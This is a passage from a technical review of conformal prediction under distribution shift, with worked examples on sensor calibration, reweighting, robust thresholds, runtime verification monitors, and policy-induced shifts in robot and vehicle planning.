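|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, noisy observations | 87.7% (10.54) | 89.8% (3.85) | 90.2% (3.71) |
| Ball, noisy motion | 86.5% (11.49) | 89.4% (2.27) | 90.5% (1.76) |
| Three-state system | 64.0% (1.46) | 89.9% (6.40) | 95.0% (2.45) |
| Road traffic | 87.1% (21.91) | 90.0% (27.81) | 92.4% (7.92) |
| Electricity | 85.7% (366.05) | 89.8% (45.74) | 91.2% (139.75) |
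| Dancing bees | 79.9% (1.65) | 86.3% (4.79) | 92.6% (0.79) |

Sun and Yu count any method below 90% coverage as invalid, which makes CPTC look better than it is. The adaptive rule was within 1 percentage point of the target on five of the six datasets. CPTC's clearer advantage is that its regions were much smaller for traffic, the bees and the three-state system. For electricity, its regions were three times as wide as the adaptive rule's, although widths varied so much between customers that the averages are not very informative.

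A further test used the true states of the simulated data and then made some of the labels wrong. Even with half of them wrong, coverage hardly changed and the intervals widened by 4% to 11%, so the method is robust to a poor state model. But the bouncing ball has only two states, so labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about its state, yet the intervals widened by at most 9%. Knowing the state can therefore explain only a small part of CPTC's performance on the two bouncing-ball datasets.

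On records of 4,000 to 10,000 steps, CPTC kept its coverage between 90.0% and 90.5%. Two methods that learn patterns in past errors during deployment also reached 90% coverage, mostly with narrower intervals than CPTC's. They had done worse on the short records, where they had little data to learn from. One of them took 8 to 10 hours to process the test data, while CPTC took less than 5 minutes.

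Sun and Yu present the long-run guarantee as free of assumptions about stationarity, but their proof requires the true and predicted states each to occur with stable long-run frequencies, and each predicted state to have a single best α_t. Seasons and weekdays may come close to meeting these conditions. An ageing sensor doesn't meet them, because its errors at dusk grow from year to year. The updates within each state can still follow such a change if it is slow.

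New and rare states are harder to handle. If a robot encounters snow for the first time and the model assigns it to a state with no stored scores, the region for that state is infinite until enough scores accumulate. If the model classifies the snow as rain, the robot uses the threshold for rain, which may be far too small. Sun and Yu acknowledge that the method adapts slowly when states change often or unpredictably, because each state needs enough readings of its own.

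### Restarting too late or too often

When calibration restarts late, coverage can stay low for many readings. Suppose the range sensor has 1,000 stored scores when its spread doubles, and the system keeps them all while it adds new ones. Coverage falls to 59% at first, and is still only 63% after 100 new readings and 81% after 1,000. A detector that restarts calibration after about 40 readings limits the worst period to those 40, which contain about 12 more misses than intended.

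A needless restart makes the threshold less precise. If a false alarm deletes 1,000 stored scores and the system applies the usual n + 1 rule, its regions are infinite until it has nine new scores. With nine, coverage averages 90%, but its standard deviation across calibration sets is 9 percentage points. Bringing that back to 1 point takes about 900 readings. A system that restarted every 50 readings would have infinite regions 18% of the time and would never have a reliable threshold.

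Whether restarting calibration is worthwhile depends on the size of the change and the number of new readings. With n new readings and a 90% target, the chance error in coverage is roughly 0.3/√n. If keeping the old data reduces coverage by d, that loss is larger than the chance error once n exceeds (0.3/d)².

| Coverage lost by keeping the old data | New readings needed before discarding them pays |
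|---|---|
| 31 points | 9, the fewest that give a finite threshold |
| 10 points | 9 |
| 3 points | 100 |
| 1 point | 900 |

It is therefore better to restart calibration immediately after a mount is knocked or a lens cracks, but to keep the old data after a small change until enough new readings have accumulated. The calculation gives equal weight to lost coverage and random error. A robot near people may need to restart sooner and accept very wide regions for a while, whereas a river gauge that only records data can wait.

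The system can keep the old scores whether it restarts or waits. If it stores them with the date and conditions, it can restore them after a false alarm or when the same conditions return.

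## Correcting for an estimated shift and guarding against a bounded one

Restarting calibration takes new labelled readings, and a robot that never receives true distances has none. Its operators can still use the old calibration data. If they know how the deployed inputs differ from the calibration inputs, they can reweight the old scores to match. If they know only that the change is no larger than some stated size, they can enlarge the prediction regions enough to maintain coverage under any change up to that size.

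### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration score by the likelihood ratio of its input,

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p is the density of inputs during calibration and q their density in deployment. A ratio of 5 means that such an input is five times as common in deployment. These weights depend on what the sensor saw, whereas the fixed weights described earlier depend on age.

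To derive the threshold, suppose someone sees the n calibration examples and the new one, outcomes included, in no particular order, and has to guess which is the new one. If it is example i, then x_i came from q and every other input came from p. The likelihood of the whole set is then q(x_i) times the product of the other p(x_j), times the probabilities of the outcomes given the inputs. Under a covariate shift, those last factors are the same whichever example is new. Dividing by the product of all the p(x_j) leaves w(x_i), so

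P(example i is the new one) = w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})).

If every ratio is 1, each example has a chance of 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, the new score is a weighted draw from the n + 1 scores, and it is at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Because the new score is unknown, the procedure treats it as infinite, as with the fixed weights. The threshold q̂ is the smallest value such that the calibration scores at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight.

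Suppose the calibration set holds 90 dry scenes and 10 rainy ones, and half the deployed scenes are rainy. Each dry scene gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each rainy scene gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every error in rain is larger than every error in dry scenes. At a 90% target, the unweighted threshold is the 91st smallest error, which is the smallest of the ten rainy errors. A new rainy error has a 1 in 11 chance of falling within that threshold, so coverage is about 9% in rain and 55% overall.

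The weighted threshold is the second largest rainy error, because leaving out two rainy errors, together with the new scene, would leave out more than a tenth of the total weight. It covers every dry scene and 9 rainy scenes in 11, which gives 91% overall. Coverage in rain is still only 82% because the guarantee remains an average over all deployed scenes.

### The cost in effective sample size

The ten rainy scenes now carry half the weight, so the threshold varies more from one calibration set to the next. The effective sample size is 36 instead of 100. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets therefore rises from 3 to 5 percentage points, by the rule of thumb used above, 0.3/√n. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the same loss of reliability, and *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) recommends the effective sample size as a warning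 sign. The effective sample size would be about 4 if only one of the 100 scenes were rainy.

Weighting also lowers the highest coverage target that gives a bounded region. In rain, the new scene has a weight of 5 out of a total of 105, or 4.8%, and its score is treated as infinite. Any target above about 95% therefore gives an unbounded region, whereas 100 unweighted examples can support 99%. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) points out that the guarantee still holds, since an unbounded region always contains the outcome. However, the robot can't use such a region for planning.

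### Learning the ratio from unlabelled inputs

The guarantee requires the true ratio, as *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes. That ratio is rarely available, but it can be estimated from inputs alone. A common method, which the WATCH monitor also uses, is to train a classifier to distinguish deployed inputs from calibration inputs. If the training set has equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives an input a probability c of being a deployed one, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). In the example, a good classifier gives a rainy scene a probability of 5/6, so the estimated ratio is 5. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a random forest as the classifier. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes an alternative that fits the ratio directly by least squares.

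Wrong weights still give exact coverage under the input distribution they imply. Under the real input distribution, the coverage lost is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) credits this bound to Lei and Candès (2021), and *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a version of it for inputs with missing values.

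The bound also limits how much coverage can be lost through clipping, which means capping large weights so that a few examples don't dominate. If a team caps the weight of rainy scenes at 2, the effective sample size doubles from 36 to 72. But the weights now represent a deployment with 29% rain instead of 50%, which can reduce coverage by at most 21 percentage points. The actual loss in this example is much smaller, because the threshold drops only to the third largest rainy error and overall coverage falls to 86%.

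Some ratios are hard to use even when they are estimated well. Suppose a vehicle's speeds are normally distributed with the same mean in calibration and deployment, but the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large in deployment. Extreme speeds then get such large weights that the variance of the weights is infinite. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that in cases like this the usual safety margins, based on the normal distribution, are invalid. It also warns that engineers who resample their calibration data to see how much a threshold would vary have to refit the weights for every resample, because the weights and the scores usually come from the same examples.

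Images are the hardest case. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, tested learned ratios on photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruption and on wildlife-camera photographs with a natural shift. They used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled deployed ones. The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per region in brackets. The last column shows their own method.

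| Photographs | No correction | Learned ratios | Transport weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, severity 1 | 78.7% (2.7) | 84.0% (5.3) | 94.8% (29.4) |
| Corrupted, severity 3 | 58.7% (3.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 93.5% (123.3) |
| Corrupted, severity 5 | 29.8% (3.3) | 48.2% (29.4) | 84.0% (265.5) |
| Wildlife cameras | 79.6% (24.4) | 80.3% (25.8) | 88.2% (46.2) |

On a synthetic regression task with few inputs, learned ratios brought coverage close to the target. On the images, they recovered less than half the lost coverage in most cases, and almost none on the wildlife photographs. One reason is that heavily corrupted images differ so much from clean ones that a classifier can tell nearly all of them apart, so few calibration images resemble a deployed one.

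The transport weights are based on comparing classifier scores rather than images. A classifier can compute a score for every possible label of an unlabelled photograph, and one of these must be the true label's score. The lowest score for each photograph gives an optimistic distribution and the highest a pessimistic one, with the real distribution between them. Correia and Louizos use this to bound the average coverage error over all possible targets, then choose calibration weights that make the bound small. The version in the table replaces the lowest score with that of a label drawn from the model's probabilities, and the highest with that of a random label. The real distribution usually lies between these two as well, but this isn't guaranteed.

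Neither version guarantees coverage at a particular target, and at severity 1 the weights overshoot. Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift before using the weights, because they can worsen coverage when there is no shift. Weighting also cannot make a poor model informative. At severity 5, even a threshold set with full knowledge of the deployed scores gave regions averaging 339 labels.

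### Carrying the weights' uncertainty into the region

A plain weighted threshold ignores the margin of error in a classifier's estimate. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) places each true weight in an interval around its estimate and then assumes the worst combination of weights, which produces a band of possible distributions for the outcome. This method can be applied to a threshold.

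1. Give every calibration score at or below the candidate threshold its lowest possible weight.
2. Give every score above it, and the new example, the highest possible weight.
3. Accept the smallest threshold at which the scores from step 1 still have a share of at least 1 − α.

In the rain example, suppose the team knows only that rain makes up between 40% and 60% of deployed scenes. A rainy scene has a weight between 4 and 6, and a dry one between 0.44 and 0.67. For a new rainy scene, the threshold rises from the second largest rainy error to the largest, and coverage in rain rises from 82% to 91%. With more data, the intervals shrink and the extra margin disappears.

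If the intervals contain all the true weights with 95% probability, a 90% threshold guarantees 85% coverage, because the 5% and 10% error rates add up. In Jonkers and Ziegel's experiments, the bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed as the sample grew. The intervals account for errors in estimating the weights, but not for a wrong assumption about the kind of shift.

### Shifts that reweighting cannot correct

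The derivation relies on outcomes depending on inputs in the same way before and after the shift. After the range sensor's mount is knocked, every estimated ratio may still be close to 1, so coverage stays at the 34% calculated earlier. Fog, which combines a covariate shift with a concept shift, causes a partial failure of the same kind.

A label shift needs different weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this method to a paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which weights each example by how much more or less common its outcome has become. If deer appear twice as often in autumn, each calibration image of a deer counts double. To set these weights, the team needs to estimate how common each species is now.

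Weighting can't correct for conditions that never occurred during calibration. *JAWS* (2022) formally requires that every kind of input that can occur in deployment had some chance of occurring in calibration. If the range sensor is first exposed to snow in deployment, there are no snowy calibration errors to count more heavily. The ratio for the snowy scene should be huge, which would make the region unbounded and so show that the planner can't trust the sensor there. Clipping removes this safeguard because, with a cap of 2, the snowy scene gets a finite region based entirely on dry and rainy errors.

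### Local calibration from images of the terrain

When the conditions fall into recognisable groups, a team can give each group its own threshold instead of using ratios. In the rain example, the dry threshold would be the 82nd smallest of the 90 dry errors, and the rainy threshold would be the largest of the ten rainy errors. Each group then has at least 90% coverage whatever the proportion of rain, as long as the distribution of errors within each group does not change.

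*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* builds such groups from images of a robot's surroundings. Its algorithm, OCULAR, bounds the error in predicting the robot's next position and velocity. An earlier method by the same team formed groups from positions on a map, so the robot had to drive a new road before the method could identify the icy stretches. OCULAR instead uses recordings from other places that look similar.

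1. Each observation consists of a depth image and a semantic image, in which every pixel has a class such as ice or asphalt. The algorithm projects both onto a flat map of the ground near the robot.
2. A neural network compresses this map to a few numbers, to which the algorithm adds the robot's velocity and intended action.
3. A decision tree, fitted on one part of the calibration data, divides these inputs into groups with similar errors.
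4. The rest of the calibration data sets a separate threshold for each group.
5. During deployment, the tree assigns the current situation to a group, and that group's threshold scales the predicted uncertainty.

A planner can then favour slow driving on ice, because the region for fast driving there is larger. The guarantee applies within each group. In simulations with a simple sensor and with a realistic camera, the algorithm reportedly matched the safety and performance of methods that need data from the test environment.

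OCULAR still assumes that the old and new transitions are exchangeable, which requires the robot to have crossed some ice already. It also assumes that ice is equally slippery everywhere. If wet ice looks like dry ice in the semantic image but is more slippery, the tree puts both in the same group, and the threshold may be too small for the wet ice.

### Regions that hold for every nearby distribution

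In a robust method, the designer sets a radius, which is the largest distance by which the deployed distribution of scores may differ from the calibration distribution. The method then finds a threshold that works for every distribution within that radius, without trying to identify the actual shift.

The simplest method assumes that the deployment distribution is within a total variation distance ε of the calibration distribution. As shown earlier, coverage can change by no more than this distance, so a threshold with coverage 1 − α + ε on the calibration distribution has coverage of at least 1 − α in deployment. With ε = 0.05, a 90% target requires the 95% quantile.

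If the radius ε is α or more, the required quantile is 100% or higher. Under some distributions within that radius, a tenth of all readings could have arbitrarily large errors, so no finite threshold is safe. The table shows how the threshold for the range sensor, whose errors are normally distributed, grows as ε approaches α.

| Radius ε | Quantile for a 90% target | Threshold | Fewest calibration examples |
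|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 4.0 cm | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 4.8 cm | 19 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 5.7 cm | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 6.3 cm | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 8.0 cm | 999 |
| 0.1 or more | none | unbounded | no number suffices |

For the ageing sensor, whose spread grows by 1% a week, a radius of 0.05 is large enough for about ten weeks. By then the original 4 cm threshold covers 86% of readings and the robust one covers 92%. After 21 weeks the distance passes 0.1 and the robust region becomes unbounded. A threshold of 4.9 cm would be enough for this particular sensor, but the method has to allow for every other change of the same size, including much worse ones.

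### Other ways of measuring the distance

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended the argument to f-divergences, a family of distances that includes total variation. Each member averages a convex function f of the likelihood ratio over the calibration distribution. Suppose a threshold has coverage β on the calibration distribution and z in deployment. Reducing each score to "covered" or "missed" cannot increase the divergence, so z must satisfy

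β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

The smallest such z is the worst-case coverage, and the method raises β until that worst case reaches the target. For the χ² divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)², and the condition simplifies to (β − z)² ≤ ε·β(1 − β). With ε = 0.1, a 90% target requires a 96% quantile. The largest possible coverage loss, β − z, shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, so for any finite ε, a quantile below 100% is enough to meet a target below 100%.

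In the rain example, the total variation distance between the two mixtures of dry and rainy scenes is 0.4, so the total variation bound gives an unbounded region. The χ² divergence is 1.78, so the χ² bound requires the 99.5% quantile and about 200 calibration scenes. Reweighting needed only the 100 scenes the team had, because it used the knowledge that the shift was towards rain. A finite χ² radius also assumes that deployment will include no condition that calibration could not have included, such as the first snow, because any such condition makes the divergence infinite.

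*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because a shift may be partly known. A single radius for both must allow for the worst combination, which makes the regions larger than necessary. In the rain example, a team could reweight the scenes, then use the weighted 95% quantile to allow for a further change of up to 0.05 in how rain affects the errors.

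Total variation and f-divergences suit faults that badly corrupt a few readings. They handle small shifts in every reading poorly, because two narrow distributions can be close together without overlapping. Optimal transport measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Aolaritei and colleagues combine both ideas in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the result to planning safe paths in changed environments. The designer chooses ε, the most that every score may move, and ρ, the fraction of scores that may move anywhere. The threshold is then the 1 − α + ρ quantile plus ε.

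Suppose the designer of the range sensor expects a knock to move the mount by at most 5 cm. Each absolute error then changes by at most 5 cm, so with ρ = 0 the threshold is 4 + 5 = 9 cm, close to the 8.1 cm that a 5 cm knock actually requires. The same knock lowers coverage by 56 points, so its total variation distance is at least 0.56, and a method based on that distance could give only an unbounded region.

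### Tests in runtime verification

Two studies apply robust thresholds to runtime verification, in which a monitor predicts during operation whether a system will meet a written requirement. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) state the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. The logic assigns each run a margin that is positive if the run meets the requirement. For example, if an aircraft has to stay above 60 feet, the margin is its lowest height minus 60 feet.

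A neural network predicts the rest of the run, and the monitor computes the margin by which the predicted run meets the requirement. Each run counts as one example, and its score is the predicted margin minus the true one. The monitor subtracts a robust threshold from each new predicted margin, and if the result is positive, the system will meet the requirement with the stated probability.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups of drones, with requirements on how they communicate. All the systems were simulated, and the main experiments used a coverage target of 80%. The last column of the table shows that target plus the radius.

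| Simulated system | Change between calibration and deployment | Radius | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 aircraft | standard deviation of height noise from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 | 94.2% |
| Robot arm moving a box | box starts 1 cm further along two axes | 0.051 | 85.1% |
| One drone in a swarm of five | reference speed from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 97.2% |
| Swarm of 5 drones | same | 0.140 | 94.0% |
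| Swarm of 7 drones | same | 0.077 | 87.7% |
| Swarm of 10 drones | same | 0.145 | 94.5% |

In 50 repetitions of the F-16 test, each with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs, only the robust monitor reached 80% coverage. The ordinary threshold also fell short for the swarm of five. For the single drone, the robust monitor's coverage was centred above 80%. Both studies plot these results as histograms without giving averages, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

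Even small changes accounted for much of the permitted error. Slowing the drones by less than 2% required a radius of 0.172, and a radius of 0.2 would have made the region unbounded. With a 90% target, the F-16 and most of the drone tests could not have produced a finite threshold. The arm study excluded runs in which the robot failed to grasp the box, so its results don't cover those failures.

Larger thresholds make a monitor less precise, since it subtracts more from every prediction and certifies fewer safe runs. Precision falls most in the interpretable versions, which bound each part of the requirement at each moment so that an operator can see what is going wrong. On the F-16, those versions were cautious enough to reach 80% even without the robust correction.

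Zhao and Zhu's group also compared three prediction networks on the swarm of five, with a 70% target and a radius of 0.217. The direct monitor covered 78%, 69% and 87% of 100 test runs, and with so few runs the 69% is compatible with the target. The interpretable versions covered every run with all three networks. The least accurate network, a transformer, gave lower bounds so cautious that they were of little use for predicting how individual runs would turn out. A robust threshold cannot compensate for a poor predictor without making the bounds less informative.

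### Where the radius could come from

The main objection to robust methods is that the designer has to know the radius before deployment, and in both studies it was estimated from runs of the deployed system. For the arm, Zhao and colleagues took 800 runs each from the calibration and deployed versions, computed the scores, fitted smooth density curves to them and measured the distance between the curves. For the drones, Zhao and colleagues used the same 500 deployed runs to estimate the radius and to test the monitor. They acknowledge that the radius is often unknown beforehand, describe it as a tuning parameter like those in robust control, and say that they estimated it only to validate the method. The tests therefore show that the thresholds work when the radius is about right, but not that a team could have chosen that radius in advance.

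A team with that many deployed runs would not need a robust method. At an 80% target, four runs are enough for ordinary conformal prediction to give a finite threshold, and 500 give a precise one. The range sensor's coverage can change by no more than the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores, which is easier to estimate than total variation. But estimating the new distribution to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 labelled readings. Those readings could set a new threshold directly, with a standard deviation in coverage of about 1 percentage point, so a robust method would be unnecessary here too.

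Estimating the radius without labels can miss a concept shift, which, as described earlier, may leave the inputs unchanged. The distance between the images would be a valid upper bound on the distance between scores if it included the outcomes, but it is often close to 1. Correia and Louizos account for concept shift by using optimistic and pessimistic distributions that allow for any true label, but they concede that the resulting bounds are loose when nothing is known about the shift.

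Past deployments offer better evidence of how far future data are likely to shift. Cauchois and colleagues develop estimators of this shift and build the estimated amount into the prediction regions. A company that has already installed its robots in nine buildings and measured true distances in each can take a simpler approach. It can compute how far each building's data have shifted from the calibration data and use the largest shift as its radius. If the buildings are exchangeable, the shift in a tenth will exceed that radius with a probability of at most 1 in 10. Exchangeability may be more plausible for buildings than for individual readings, but nine buildings provide little evidence about a warehouse with mirrored walls.

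Sometimes the design of the system determines the radius. In the arm experiment, the box started at a random point in a square 20 cm wide, and in deployment the square moved by 1 cm along each axis. The two squares share 90.25% of their area, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions is 0.0975. If nothing else changes, the distance between the distributions of any score computed from the runs can't be larger, although excluding failed grasps could alter this slightly. An engineer could have calculated this radius before the arm moved. With an 80% target, a radius of 0.0975 requires the 89.75% quantile. The radius for the drones' change of speed can't be calculated this way because the change affects the whole of every run.

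A team that cannot justify any radius can instead calculate how large a change its existing margin withstands. Suppose a doorway leaves the robot 6 cm on each side, and 98.6% of the range sensor's calibration errors are within that distance. Coverage then stays at 90% or more for any change up to a total variation distance of 0.086. The ageing sensor takes about 18 weeks to change that much, which gives the team a deadline for recalibration, although a knock to the mount can cause a larger change in a second.

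## Shifts caused by the system's own actions

A robot that plans with prediction regions changes the data it later collects. Suppose a hospital delivery robot predicts where people in a corridor will walk, and its team calibrates the predictions on runs in which the robot passed close to people. Most people stepped aside early and then walked straight. The team sets a threshold of 0.6 m to cover 90% of the prediction errors, so the robot now keeps 0.6 m further from every predicted path. This leaves a gap beside the robot, and some people cut through it. Their paths are harder to predict, so the threshold covers fewer than 90% of the new errors. Recomputing the threshold from the new errors would change the robot's route again, which would also change people's behaviour.

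A *policy-induced shift* is a change in the data caused by a change in the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. It can happen even when the world doesn't change. For example, suppose a robot has a range sensor whose errors grow with distance. If the robot starts keeping a wider margin from obstacles and so stays in the middle of a hall, it measures the walls from further away and its errors grow, although the hall and the sensor are the same.

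*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case with a single vehicle near a wall. The controller relies on a model that predicts that positive commands move the vehicle away from the wall, when they actually move it closer. During calibration the command is always −0.3, which moves the vehicle safely away, and the model errors in those runs give a 90% threshold of about 1.34. When the controller allows for errors of that size, it issues large positive commands near the wall, and every run ends in a crash. The model error exceeds 1.34 in every run, so coverage falls to zero.

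Ageing and weather cause shifts whatever the team does, but a policy-induced shift begins only when the policy changes. The team therefore knows the date in advance and can reduce the shift by making a smaller policy change. The long-run threshold rules described earlier still meet their average target when the system's actions affect its own data, but they do not guarantee performance in the first runs under a new policy.

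### Recalibrating until threshold and behaviour agree

The most direct remedy is to run the robot with the new threshold, recompute the threshold from the new errors, and repeat. Suppose that when the robot uses a threshold of q metres, the threshold it needs for 90% coverage is 0.6 + 0.4q. The 0.6 m comes from people's ordinary unpredictability, and the 0.4q from those who cut through the gap. The table starts from the calibration runs, in which q was zero. The coverage figures assume normally distributed errors with mean zero.

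| Round | Threshold in use | Threshold needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 0.84 m | 76% |
| 2 | 0.84 m | 0.94 m | 86% |
| 3 | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 89% |
| Limit | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 90% |

The threshold in use equals the threshold needed at 1 m, the *fixed point*, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Each round multiplies the distance from this point by the slope, 0.4, so the threshold settles quickly.

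If the slope exceeds 1, the distance from the fixed point grows instead. The map q → −0.2 + 1.2q also has its fixed point at 1 m, but a threshold of 1.10 m leads to 1.12, 1.14 and 1.17 m, and eventually the robot can't get down the corridor. If the slope is below −1, the threshold alternates between values above and below the fixed point, moving further away each time. Under q → 2.2 − 1.2q, a threshold of 1.10 m leads to 0.88, 1.14 and 0.83 m.

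Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study this procedure for vehicles that react to one another. They smooth the updates by moving the threshold only a fraction γ of the way to its new value, which changes the slope from s to 1 − γ + γs. With γ = 0.5, a slope of −1.2 becomes −0.1 and the swings die out. A slope of 1.2 becomes 1.1, so the threshold still diverges, and no amount of smoothing brings the slope below 1.

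Binny and Dixit prove convergence when the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how far the threshold moves when the distribution of the vehicles' paths shifts, and the second is how far that distribution shifts when the threshold moves. They argue that the first is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but it can be much larger, because their theorem measures shifts by the average distance that probability has to move. For example, if errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, moving the 5% of errors between 0.90 and 0.95 m up to 0.95 m raises the 90% threshold by 5 cm, while the average movement over all errors is only about 1 mm.

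Even when the condition holds, the safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point. The robot in the table has 76% coverage in its first round, and the theorem does not rule out lower coverage.

### Tests with two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that start on a circle and drive to roughly opposite points, each predicting the others' paths with a neural network. Repeated calibration used four rounds of 250 runs each, and the comparison method used 1,000 runs at once. Another version also retrained the prediction network in every round. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without any collisions.

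| Simulation and method | Missed predictions | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles (target 15%), calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles (target 10%), calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
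| Three vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

Without prediction regions, the collision rate was 43% with two vehicles and 35% with three. Calibrating once prevented most of these collisions. However, the regions were far too large in the two-vehicle test, where some runs ended in deadlock, and they missed four times as often as intended in the three-vehicle test. A team that calibrates only once therefore can't assume that the policy-induced shift will make its system more cautious.

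The intermediate rounds were sometimes unsafe. With two vehicles and no retraining, misses went from 0.2% in the first round to 16.6% in the second, above the 15% target, and collisions rose from zero to 6.5% before falling again. With three vehicles and retraining, misses were 71%, 27%, 12% and 7% in successive rounds. These rounds were simulated, but the same failures on a street would put people at risk.

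In the test with three vehicles and no retraining, misses ended slightly above the target, and the thresholds started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. All three vehicles used prediction regions, whereas only one did in the two-vehicle test, and this difference may have affected the result. Suppose the threshold each vehicle needs rises by 0.4 m for every metre added to any vehicle's threshold, including its own. If all the vehicles recalibrate together, the slope is 0.8 for two vehicles, which is stable, and 1.2 for three, which is unstable. Adding a vehicle can therefore destabilise a group even if each vehicle responds only mildly. With three vehicles, responses of −0.4 would add up to −1.2 and produce growing swings. Binny and Dixit saw oscillations that were worse with less smoothing, which fits a negative slope.

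### Adding a margin for the change of plan

Starting with a very large threshold does not always keep the system safe in every round. It does for the corridor robot, whose threshold goes from 2 m to 1.40 m and then 1.16 m, always above what the robot needs. But if people dodge more when the robot comes closer, the threshold needed could be 1.4 − 0.4q, where q is the current threshold. At 2 m the robot barely disturbs anyone, so the errors give a new threshold of 0.6 m. The robot then passes much closer to people and needs 1.16 m, so its coverage is only about 60%.

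*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows in advance for people's response to a change of policy. It is a form of robust widening in which the allowance depends on the planned change. Each run counts as one example, and its score is the largest distance between a person's predicted and true positions at any moment.

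1. Run the current policy, which uses threshold r, and compute a new threshold q from the scores.
2. Find a bound β on how far anyone's path can move per unit of change in the robot's commands.
3. Find a bound L on how much the commands change per metre of change in the threshold.
4. Set κ = βL. Changing the threshold from r to r′ can then raise any score by at most κ|r′ − r|, which is the *score-sensitivity margin*.
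5. Choose the smallest r′ that satisfies r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The last step is circular, because the margin depends on the threshold it helps to set, but for κ below 1 the inequality has a simple solution. If q is no larger than r, the threshold shrinks, |r′ − r| equals r − r′, and rearranging gives

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

If q is larger than r, the threshold grows to r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.4 and a start at 2 m, the rule gives a threshold of (0.6 + 0.8)/1.4 = 1.0 m for people who dodge, which is exactly what the robot needs. For people who cut through the gap, it gives 1.57 m when 1.23 m would be enough. The rule has to cover both responses, so the robot is sometimes more cautious than necessary. If the team had wrongly set κ to 0.2, the threshold for people who dodge would be 0.83 m, and coverage would be about 80%.

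Raising the threshold requires a larger adjustment than lowering it. With κ = 0.9, if the measured threshold is 10 cm above the current one, the current threshold must increase by 1 m.

Unlike plain recalibration, this method guarantees coverage after every update, provided that the bounds are right, the first policy is safe, and the planner can find a route that respects the new threshold. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration runs, and to get it the team has to read the threshold at a stricter quantile,

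1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For a 90% target, δ = 5% and n = 200 runs, this is the 98.7% quantile, or the 198th smallest of 200 scores. With fewer than 150 runs, the formula gives a quantile level above 100%. A robot that passes the same crossing ten times a day would need 15 days of data for each update, and the weather and the sensor may also change during that time.

The 5% chance of falling short of the promised coverage also applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the guaranteed probability that all of them have that coverage is only 36%. Raising that guarantee to 95% takes about 300 runs per update.

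The convergence proof assumes more than the safety guarantee does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the threshold settles near its fixed point if κ is below 1/3. The 1/3 limit comes from the case where the threshold must grow. If the threshold starts too large and sampling error is negligible, their algebra implies that it shrinks steadily towards the fixed point for any κ below 1.

### Simulated pedestrians, quadcopters and a maze

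In the first test, a car passes a pedestrian who moves away from it, and the predictor ignores this reaction. Each update used 1,000 runs, and the coverage target was 90%. With the margin, the threshold settled at about 0.78 units of distance within a few updates, and coverage stayed at or above the target. When the researchers recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the threshold stopped changing. As in the dodging example, this was probably because the car began with a very large threshold, hardly disturbed the pedestrian, and so measured errors that were too small. Thresholds computed only once, at about 0.54, also gave coverage near zero.

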